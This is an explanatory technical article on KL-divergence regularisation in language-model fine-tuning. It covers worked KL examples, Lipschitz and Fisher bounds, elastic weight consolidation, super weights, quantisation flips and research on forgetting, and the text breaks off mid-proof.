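# KL regularisation in fine-tuning: keeping a model's outputs close to the original, and why close weights are not enough

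## Output distributions, fine-tuning and the KL divergence

KL regularisation limits how much a language model changes when developers train it further. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model, π0. During training, they compare its output probabilities with those of the version being trained, called the fine-tuned model, π, and add a penalty that grows with the difference. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) describes a penalty of this kind as the most popular restraint in its area, present in most implementations as of 2026.

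### From text to probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed list of them. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for". The illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33, and divides the rest among the other tokens. The network computes these probabilities using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, has 405 billion weights.

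To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. Suppose the draw gives "all". In Jurafsky and Martin's example the probability of "the" as the next token is now 0.77. The probability that the model continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works at any length. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y1, y2 and so on up to yT,

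π(y|x) = π(y1|x) × π(y2|x, y1) × … × π(yT|x, y1, …, yT−1).

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) includes a special end-of-text symbol in the product. This makes the product the probability that the response consists of exactly these words, rather than the probability that it begins with them. A language model in this sense is a probability distribution over all finite texts, of which there are infinitely many.

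The product for a response of several hundred tokens is tiny, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms for "all the" are −0.82 and −0.26, which add up to −1.08.

The term "output distribution" refers both to the probabilities of all possible next tokens after a given text and to the probabilities of all possible complete responses to a given prompt. Here, a model's behaviour means its output distribution on a stated set of inputs. Two models with different weights but the same output probabilities on those inputs therefore behave identically. Behaviour also includes the probabilities of responses that nobody has yet seen. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in a thousand behaves differently from a model that never does, even though a tester who asks each of them ten times will almost certainly see no harmful answer.

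### Fine-tuning and its side effects

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. It might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as Lambert points out, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model, including one that developers have already fine-tuned.

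In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts together with the responses they want. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token in those responses, given the tokens before it. Formally, it minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over the examples. The model generates no text during this process; the algorithm only computes the probability the model assigns to the collected responses. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became the standard one around the launch of ChatGPT, used on the order of 10,000 examples, and the more recent open recipe Tülu 3 uses about a million.

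In reinforcement learning, the model generates a response to a prompt, some procedure scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The score normally applies to the whole response, and the training objective usually subtracts a KL penalty from it. If a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model.

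Either form of training can change all the weights or train only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

A model uses the same weights for every input, so an adjustment that raises the probability of a good answer to one prompt also shifts probabilities after other prompts, including ones that nobody considered when choosing the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for this personality turned out to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Only responses under the Nerdy instructions could earn that reward, but as mentions increased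 in those responses, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions. Part of the spread probably came from developers reusing the model's outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, so the case does not isolate the effect of shared weights. It still shows that developers who check only the inputs used in training can miss changes in the model's responses to other inputs.

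### The KL divergence

To limit such changes one first has to measure them. For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. In words: draw an outcome from P, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under P and its probability under Q, and average over many draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

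Suppose a question allows only the answers "Yes" and "No". The fine-tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The log-ratio is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 for "Yes" and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.511 for "No". The average log-ratio over the fine-tuned model's answers is therefore 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082 nats. Since e to the power 0.082 is about 1.09, an answer from the fine-tuned model is, on a geometric average, about 9% more probable under that model than under the reference model.

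Swapping the two models' roles changes the sign of the log-ratios. The weights become 0.5 and 0.5 because the answers now come from the reference model, and the KL divergence is 0.087 nats.

The log-ratio for a single outcome can be negative, as it was for "No", but its average over P, the KL divergence, cannot be. This follows from the fact that log r is never larger than r − 1. If we set r = Q(x)/P(x) and average over P, the right-hand side becomes the total probability that Q gives to the outcomes possible under P, minus one. This is at most zero, so the average of log [Q(x)/P(x)] is too. The KL divergence is that average with its sign reversed, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

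The gap between the two divergences, 0.082 and 0.087, grows quickly as one of the probabilities gets small. If the fine-tuned model answers "Yes" with probability 0.99 and "No" with probability 0.01, while the reference model gives each answer probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.64 nats with the fine-tuned model first and 1.61 nats with the reference model first. The second value is larger because it is an average over the reference model's answers, half of which are "No", whereas only 1% of the fine-tuned model's answers are.

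If the fine-tuned model stops answering "No", KL(π||π0) rises only to 0.69 nats, while KL(π0||π) becomes infinite. The divergence is infinite whenever the second distribution gives probability zero to an output that has nonzero probability under the first. Language models avoid this in normal operation because their final step gives every token a probability above zero. The problem returns when a program sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

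KL(π||π0), which averages over the fine-tuned model's outputs, is called the reverse KL and is the usual penalty in reinforcement learning. KL(π0||π), which averages over the reference model's outputs, is called the forward KL and is more common in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another. Practitioners often call either one a "KL distance", but Lambert notes that this is imprecise because a true distance would be the same in both directions.

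### From single tokens to whole responses

The Yes-or-No example had one token. Real responses have many, and the divergence between two distributions over complete responses might seem to be a different quantity from the divergence between two next-token distributions. The chain rule connects them:

KL(π(·|x) || π0(·|x)) = E [ Σ KL(π(·|h) || π0(·|h)) ].

Here h is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far. The sum runs over the positions in the response, and E is the average over responses drawn from π. The sequence divergence is therefore the expected sum of the per-token divergences on text that π generates.

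*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that the KL divergence over whole responses is the sum of the average per-token divergences. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. The log-ratio at each position depends only on the text up to and including that position, so later tokens don't affect its average. Averaging it over the next token, given the text so far, gives the per-token divergence.

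Extending the example to a second token illustrates this. After "Yes", the response ends in both models. After "No", the fine-tuned model adds "thanks" with probability 0.9 and "way" with probability 0.1, while the reference model gives each of them 0.5. The divergence at the first token is 0.082 nats, as before. At the second token it is 0.368 nats, but only after "No", which the fine-tuned model produces 30% of the time. The total is therefore 0.082 + 0.3 × 0.368, or 0.193 nats. The fine-tuned model gives the complete responses "Yes", "No thanks" and "No way" probabilities of 0.7, 0.27 and 0.03, and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Calculating the divergence directly from these probabilities gives the same total.

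The weight of 0.3 matters because a large disagreement between the models counts for little if it comes after text that the first model rarely writes. With the reference model first, "No" has a weight of 0.5, the per-token divergences also change, and the total rises to 0.343 nats. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) concludes that, in general, choosing a divergence over whole responses also determines which model's text the comparison uses. A penalty defined token by token can combine either direction of the divergence with text from any source, but the sum does not necessarily equal the sequence divergence in either direction.

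The KL divergence over a whole response also depends on the response's length. A per-token divergence of 0.01 nats is small, far below the 0.082 of the first example, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 5 nats. The fine-tuned model's responses are then typically about 150 times as probable under that model as under the reference model. Interpreting a reported KL figure therefore requires knowing whether it is per token or per response, and how long the responses were. When there are many prompts, the usual figure is an average over them, as Amini and colleagues observe, so it also depends on which prompts were chosen.

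### Restraining the weights or the outputs

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its outputs, so a developer who wants the new model to stay near the old one can penalise changes in either. A weight penalty might be the sum of the squared differences between the new weights and the old. (Ordinary weight decay instead pulls the weights towards zero, which can move them further from where they started.) A weight penalty requires no text and no second model to run, and it doesn't refer to particular inputs. An output penalty uses the KL divergence, which requires the reference model's probabilities as well as the new model's, and somebody has to choose the texts on which to compare them. The reason to do this extra work is that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effects. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a strong enough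 pull towards the original weights preserved the model's internal representations, but fine-tuning could still suppress a behaviour because this took only a small weight change. According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), the weight penalty is weaker because it limits the size of the change without regard to which stored facts the change disturbs, whereas a KL penalty acts directly on the disturbed probabilities.

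## Why close weights do not guarantee close behaviour

If small changes in the weights could cause only small changes in the outputs, a weight penalty would keep the model's behaviour close to the original on every prompt, including those no tester thought of. The standard mathematical argument for this uses a correct inequality, but one constant in it can be too large for the inequality to guarantee close behaviour.

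### The Lipschitz argument

Let f(θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on a given input. The function f is Lipschitz in the weights, with constant L, if

‖f(θ) − f(θ0)‖ ≤ L × ‖θ − θ0‖

for all the weight settings under consideration. The double bars denote a length, for example the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. If L is 2, moving the weights a distance of 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.02. A developer who knows L, and finds it small, can therefore limit the output distance by limiting the weight distance alone.

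A deep network has no single L for all possible weights. Take a network that multiplies its input x by two weights in turn, so that its output is a·b·x. Raising a by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01·b·x, and b can be any number. A finite L exists only once someone confines the weights to a region, for instance by capping the size of each weight matrix at some number R. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, give a known constant of this kind for plain layered networks. With D layers, at most W units per layer and inputs no larger than m, it is

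(W·m + 1) × W × D² × R^(D−1),

where the weight distance is the largest change in any single weight. For ten layers of 1,000 units, with R = 2 and m = 1, this comes to about 5 × 10^10. To guarantee that the outputs move by less than 1 in total, no weight may change by more than about 2 × 10^−11. The 16-bit formats in which people usually store language models could not even record such a change in most weights.

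The true constant may be far smaller than this formula suggests, but finding it is computationally hard. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers therefore bound each component separately and combine the results. The paper studies sensitivity to inputs, which is closely related because changing an early layer's weights changes the inputs to later layers. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained transformers while enforcing a limit on L. They first had to modify the attention mechanism, because the standard version has no finite constant for all inputs. Their model with 145 million weights and L below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on web text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they loosened the limit enough to match the ordinary model, the bound was 10^264.

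On a batch of 393,000 tokens, however, none of the internal values of the model with this bound exceeded 160, while the ordinary model's reached 148,480. Real text evidently comes nowhere near the worst case. The bound of 10^264 is therefore useless as a guarantee, and it doesn't show that the model is that sensitive.

### How changes compound across layers

The constants grow so quickly because each layer acts on the output of the layer before. In the network a·b·x, raising both weights by 10% raises the output by 21%, since 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, proved a general version for multilayer perceptrons, which alternate weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function. Suppose a perceptron f has matrices W1 to WD, and changing them by ΔW1 to ΔWD produces the network f̃. Then

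‖f̃(x) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≤ K^D × [ (1 + ‖ΔW1‖/‖W1‖) × … × (1 + ‖ΔWD‖/‖WD‖) − 1 ].

The relative change in the output is at most K^D times the number obtained by adding 1 to the relative change in each layer, multiplying the results together and subtracting 1, where K = (β/α)κ². α and β are the smallest and largest factors by which the nonlinear function can scale the length of a vector or the gap between two vectors. κ is an upper limit on how unevenly the matrices, including the matrices of changes, stretch different directions. In the most favourable case, K equals 1.

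Even then, changing every layer by 1% allows the output to change by up to 17% in a network of 16 layers and by up to 170% in one of 100 layers. If K is 2, the extra factor for 16 layers is 65,536, and the same 1% changes allow the output to change by up to about 11,000 times its size.

The theorem doesn't cover attention, and it doesn't cover LoRA even in a perceptron, because a low-rank change leaves most directions untouched and so makes κ infinite. But the compounding does happen in trained networks. Bernstein and colleagues trained perceptrons with 2 and 16 layers to recognise handwritten digits, froze them at ten points during training, and shifted every layer by the same relative amount along its gradient. The loss grew roughly exponentially with the size of the shift in the 16-layer network, and much more mildly in the 2-layer one. A random shift would have done less damage, because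 the loss changes fastest along the gradient, but fine-tuning also follows gradients.

### Small moves that matter and large moves that don't

A loose bound leaves open whether close weights give close behaviour in practice, but a small example shows that they need not. Suppose a model has a single weight w and answers "Yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = 100w is the logit, the raw score that the model's last step converts into a probability. Increasing w from 0 to 0.05 raises the logit from 0 to 5 and the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.993. The reverse KL is then 0.65 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for a reference model that gives both answers equal probability.

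Here too, the probability is Lipschitz in w, with a constant of 25, so moving w by 0.05 can change the probability by at most 1.25. This bound doesn't rule out any possible change, because a probability can never change by more than 1.

Weight distance depends on the scale at which a network stores its parameters, even though that scale has no effect on the output distribution. If the model stored v = 100w instead of w, the same change in behaviour would take a move of 5 instead of 0.05.

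Two networks can also behave identically when their weights are far apart. Suppose a network has two hidden units, A and B. Unit A multiplies the input by 3, unit B multiplies it by 1, and each then applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The network outputs 1 times A's value plus 2 times B's value. Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output for any input, because the network adds the same two numbers in the other order. But the four weights change from (3, 1, 1, 2) to (1, 3, 2, 1), a Euclidean distance of 3.2, while the original weight vector has a length of only 3.9. A layer of 1,000 hidden units has more than 10^2,500 such orderings, all of which compute the same function.

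Rescaling works in a similar way. If a ReLU unit has incoming weights u and an outgoing weight v, multiplying u by any positive number λ and dividing v by λ leaves the output unchanged, but the distance between the old and new weights grows without limit as λ increases. Gonon and colleagues point out that bounds based on ordinary weight norms can therefore be arbitrarily loose. They instead compare products of weights along each path from input to output, in which λ cancels. The resulting bound covers many image networks but not attention, and it requires each weight to keep its sign. Transformers can also be rescaled. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so in models that don't normalise the two separately, doubling one weight matrix and halving the other leaves the score unchanged.

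A defender of weight distance can reply that fine-tuning doesn't swap units, because it starts from the reference model and follows the gradient, and swapping two units doesn't improve the loss. This is a fair reply to the second kind of failure, but not to the first. It is also a reason to look more closely at changes near the starting point, where one can do better than a worst-case bound.

### The Fisher approximation

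Suppose training moves the weights from θ0 to θ0 + Δθ. For each possible output y, let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y) at θ0. This is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the log-probability of y rises as that weight rises. To second order,

log π(y) ≈ log π0(y) + g(y)ᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀH(y)Δθ,

where H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives. The forward KL is the average of log π0(y) − log π(y) over outputs from the reference model, so

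KL(π0||π) ≈ −E[g(y)]ᵀΔθ − ½ ΔθᵀE[H(y)]Δθ.

The first term is zero. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0, and E[g(y)] is the sum of those rates. Differentiating the same sum once more shows that E[H(y)] equals minus the average of g(y)g(y)ᵀ. Statisticians call this last average the Fisher information matrix, F. The result is

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

The reverse KL has the same approximation, because the two directions differ only in terms of third order and above.

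The formula resembles a squared weight distance, except that F weights each direction by its effect on the outputs. Suppose F assigns one direction a value of 2,500 and another a value of 0.01. For a step of 0.02 in the first direction, the formula gives ½ × 2,500 × 0.0004, or 0.5 nats. The same step in the second direction gives only 0.000002 nats. Reaching 0.5 nats in that direction would take a step of 10, which is five hundred times as long, so the length of a weight change is a very poor guide to the KL divergence unless its direction is also known.

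*Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks* (Raghavan, Li and Thomson, 2020) demonstrated this with VGG-11, an image classifier. The paper used squared output differences in place of the KL divergence, which leads to a matrix of the same kind. The network sorted small photographs into ten classes with 91% accuracy. After random weight changes of length 1, accuracy stayed between 88% and 91%. A change of the same size, chosen along the sensitive directions, reduced accuracy to 13%, barely better than guessing, and the network classified most of the photographs as cars.

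Fewer than one direction in 10,000 was sensitive by their criterion, so a random change to the weights almost always misses the sensitive directions. Fine-tuning, however, raises the probability of a response by moving the weights along the gradient of its log-probability, and F is built from such gradients. A model's robustness to random noise is therefore poor evidence that it will be robust to training.

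The one-weight model shows the range over which the approximation holds. At w = 0, the gradient of the log-probability is +50 for "Yes" and −50 for "No", so F, the average of the squared gradients, is 2,500.

| Move from w = 0 | Probability of "Yes" | Fisher estimate | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.525 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.120 |
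| 0.05 | 0.993 | 3.1 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

All three figures agree for the smallest move, but for the largest, the estimate is nearly five times the reverse KL. This is because F measures the sensitivity at a probability of 0.5, and the sensitivity drops as the probability approaches 1.

The estimate can also be too low. If w moves from −0.05, where "Yes" has a probability of 0.007, to 0, the estimate is only 0.08 nats because the sensitivity at the starting point is low. The reverse KL is 1.81 nats and the forward KL is 0.65. This kind of underestimate is more worrying than an overestimate, and it arises when a response that the reference model almost never gave becomes common after training.

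Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, provides some evidence of where the formula stops working for language models. Felicio writes the approximation in terms of logits, with the KL divergence equal to about half the variance of the logit changes when each token is weighted by its original probability. In the one-weight model, the logit for "Yes" rises by 5 and the logit for "No" by 0, so half the variance is again 3.1. Felicio added random noise of increasing strength to the weights and found that the quadratic relationship held up to a divergence of roughly 0.25 nats per token.

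### Elastic weight consolidation

For a model with seven billion weights, F has about 5 × 10^19 entries, far too many to store. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps only the diagonal, one number Fi for each weight. When a network that has learned task A goes on to task B, the training objective becomes

loss on B + (λ/2) Σ Fi (θi − θA,i)²,

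where θA,i is the value of weight i after task A. Apart from the coefficient λ, the penalty is the Fisher approximation with all the off-diagonal entries set to zero. EWC is thus a weight penalty that tries to imitate an output penalty. It lets the algorithm move unimportant weights freely and holds important ones in place. It doesn't escape the choice of texts, however, because somebody has to decide on which inputs to compute F.

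EWC drops the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix, so it ignores how weights act together. If the single weight in the earlier example is split into two, so that z = 100(w1 + w2), then raising w1 by 0.01 and lowering w2 by 0.01 leaves the output unchanged. Raising both by 0.01 lifts the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.88, and the full Fisher formula estimates the KL divergence at 0.5 nats. With λ = 1, the EWC penalty is 0.25 in both cases.

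EWC's other weakness is that it measures F once and relies on that measurement for the rest of training. In *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 on a sequence of tasks and repeatedly recomputed the gradient for the same example. The gradient gradually turned away from its original direction, until the early measurements no longer represented the current ones. Zhang et al. consider this drift a key reason why methods such as EWC fail over long sequences of tasks. The model has left the region where the formula's second-order approximation is accurate. Direct tests against output penalties are needed to tell whether EWC still works well enough, and on one small benchmark an output penalty did better.

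### Measuring both distances

That benchmark comes from *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, in which Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) tested the assumption that the distance between two networks' weights reflects the distance between the functions they compute. To measure the distance between functions, they gave both versions of a network the same batch of images, took the squared difference between their class probabilities, and averaged it over the batch. A few hundred images were enough to estimate this distance to within a few percent.

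In an image classifier with four convolutional layers, trained from random weights, the function tended to change less in epochs (full passes through the training data) when the weights moved further. This negative correlation held for most of training. Between individual updates, the correlation between weight change and function change was positive late in training but weaker early on, when the network was learning fastest. Function change per unit of weight change fell as training progressed and levelled off at about the same time as the test error.

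In one comparison, weight distance and function distance, both measured from the starting point, rose together in a clean curve. This comparison is the most like a fine-tuning penalty, which also measures from the start. But both distances tend to grow during any single run, so a correlation along one run is a weak test. The slope of the curve also changed during the run, so the same increase in weight distance corresponded to different amounts of function change at different stages.

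A related experiment offers somewhat more support for using weight distance. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) made two copies of each of several untrained image networks and trained them on the same data in different orders. They then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two trained copies. Both copies worked well, but partway along the line the error rose to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network, even though every point on the line is closer to each copy than the copies are to each other. When they made the copies after 3% of training for one network and 20% for another, this rise in error disappeared.

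Fine-tuning starts from a model that has finished pretraining, so its conditions are probably closer to the more stable ones of the later copies. Moving in a straight line between trained versions may then preserve accuracy fairly well. But accuracy captures little of the rest of the output distribution, and it depends on the test set. In a handwritten-digit experiment in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), classifiers a fixed distance from the best one could keep their accuracy on the original kind of images while losing much of it on another kind. Checking outputs only on the original kind would have missed this loss, and the weight distance did not indicate which images would be affected.

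### Single weights in large language models

Models with billions of weights largely average out such effects when the damage is random, but there are exceptions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting one particular weight of Llama-7B to zero destroys the model's ability to write text. Average accuracy on seven question sets fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Perplexity (e raised to the average negative log-probability per token) on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, which means the log-probability of the correct next token fell by an average of 5.4 nats.

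For comparison, they left this "super weight" alone and set 7,000 other very large weights to zero. Some of these were larger than the super weight, so the model moved further in Euclidean distance. Accuracy slipped to 69.2%, and log-probability fell by 0.07 nats per token.

The super weight sits in an early layer, where it amplifies one internal value to an enormous size. This value passes through all the later layers and helps keep the probabilities of common words such as "the" low. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous value by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way.

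Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, reproduced the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, they instead zeroed the largest weights in the relevant matrices, which had no measurable effect, so a weight's size is no guide to its importance. They take this result as a sign that the phenomenon isn't universal. They may be right, but Yu and colleagues locate super weights by the spikes they cause in internal values, and a search by size could have missed them.

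Newer designs may be less fragile. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), only a small subset of experts produces exceptionally large internal values. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched several such models for single weights with the same power, and only Qwen3-MoE lost the ability to write coherent text.

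Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't set weights to zero, and it seems to leave super weights alone. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same positions in models before and after instruction training, and in Subramanian and colleagues' LoRA runs the average size of these weights changed by 0.03%. So super weights are a counterexample to the claim that close weights guarantee close behaviour, but they don't describe well what usually goes wrong in fine-tuning. The closest thing to a training test is an experiment on OLMo-1B, in which training only 4,096 top-ranked candidate super weights cut accuracy on a four-choice science test from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64%, though in a single run.

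### Rounding every weight

Quantisation is a much more common kind of weight change. To save memory, developers store each weight with fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of a few allowed values (16 with 4 bits). Almost every weight changes slightly, and developers usually check whether accuracy on standard tests stays the same.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six quantisation schemes with the original 16-bit models on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the originals, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This figure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it.

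The two kinds of flip nearly cancel, even though a model has more right answers to lose and several ways to get each question wrong. This is because wrong answers tend to have a smaller margin, which is the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On a broad multiple-choice test, the average margin of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding changes the probabilities slightly, which is more likely to reverse a small margin than a large one. With one 4-bit scheme, the model changed 5% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarises earlier work by Proskurina and colleagues, which also suggests that quantisation mainly affects questions about which the original model was already unsure.

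In Dutta and colleagues' data, flips and KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.98 on the same multiple-choice test. Felicio examined this relationship on a larger scale, in 802 altered copies of 19 language models, and counted a flip when the model's most probable next token changed. The same nominal amount of rounding had very different effects. At 4 bits, the typical divergence was about 0.11 nats per token, but it reached 0.75 for some combinations of model and text.

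For a given model and text, the share of flipped tokens grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. Under the Fisher approximation, this is because a small disturbance moves the margin in proportion to its size but raises the KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. Halving the number of flips therefore requires cutting the divergence to about a quarter. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token could correspond to anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flipped, depending on the model and text.

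Within a single model and text, however, the way the weights had changed hardly affected the relationship between KL divergence and flips. Felicio's copies included models with rounded weights, many weights set to zero, random noise in every weight, or entire layers missing. For each kind of damage, a curve relating flips to KL divergence, fitted only to the other kinds, predicted the flips to within about 5.5%.

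## Weight change and output change compared in experiments

The altered copies that Felicio studied had been damaged to no purpose, for example by rounding or noise. Fine-tuning moves the weights towards a goal, and a developer wants to know what happens to everything outside that goal. Researchers have asked which measure of change, taken after training, best predicts how much a model has forgotten, and which restraint, applied during training, best prevents forgetting. These questions can have different answers, because a measure can track forgetting when both have the same cause, and penalising the measure might then leave the cause in place.

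### Which measure predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also fine-tuned a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot-control models on opening and closing drawers.

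Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting. The contrast was sharpest in maths, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a steep drop on the other tests. On the chemistry task, supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all faced the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

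Such runs take too much compute to repeat under hundreds of conditions, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small imitation called ParityMNIST. The network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and outputs a digit, which counts as correct if it has the same parity. For a picture of a 4, "0", "4" and "8" are all correct. Many different output distributions are therefore fully correct, as they are for most questions put to a language model. The researchers first trained the network, a three-layer perceptron, on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. In one supervised version, every even digit had the label "0" and every odd digit the label "1". In another, each label was chosen at random, from "0" and "4" for even digits and from "1" and "5" for odd digits. Counting checkpoints saved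 during training, each method produced about 500 models.

For each candidate measure, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from the measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

| Measure of change from the reference model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
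| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (the most it can stretch an input) | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activations, sum of absolute changes (L1) | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

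The KL divergences predicted forgetting far better than the other measures, but not all the other output measures did better than the weight measures. The Euclidean distance between output probabilities also describes behaviour, yet it predicted forgetting slightly less well than Fisher-weighted weight distance, so the choice of output measure matters.

The Fisher-weighted result is also the strongest evidence against weight distance as a predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, clothing, but measured the KL divergence only on digits. The weight measure therefore used information about the old task that the KL divergence lacked, and it was still clearly the worse predictor.

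In the language models, the curve for the forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this cannot distinguish noise from a missing variable. They report that no weight measure tracked forgetting consistently across their experiments, but they give R² values for weight change only for the small network, so the size of the KL divergence's advantage in language models remains unknown.

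Low KL divergence and little forgetting might be correlated only because reinforcement learning happens to produce both. To test this, the researchers varied the labels used for supervised fine-tuning. For each digit, they computed an "oracle" labelling, the one closest in KL divergence to the reference model among all those with perfect parity. It keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the correct labels and drops the wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning on oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh network on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, and it matched the first network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The two arbitrary labellings gave different trade-offs, but forgetting followed the same curve when plotted against KL divergence. In this small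 setting, forgetting depended more on the distribution the network learned than on the training algorithm.

The definition of KL divergence doesn't explain why a divergence measured on digits should predict errors on clothing. Individual training steps offer one clue. Steps with a larger KL change on digits tended to move the weights more nearly in the direction that raises the error on clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism.

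### Why on-policy training moves less

Their explanation for the advantage of reinforcement learning starts from a short lemma. Let p be a model's distribution over responses to a prompt, and let p(S) be the total probability of the correct ones. Draw responses from p and throw away the wrong ones. What remains is a filtered distribution, which gives each correct response y the probability p(y)/p(S). The lemma is that, of all distributions containing only correct responses, this one has the smallest reverse KL from p. To see why, take any distribution q over correct responses. Because p(y) equals p(S) times the filtered probability of y,

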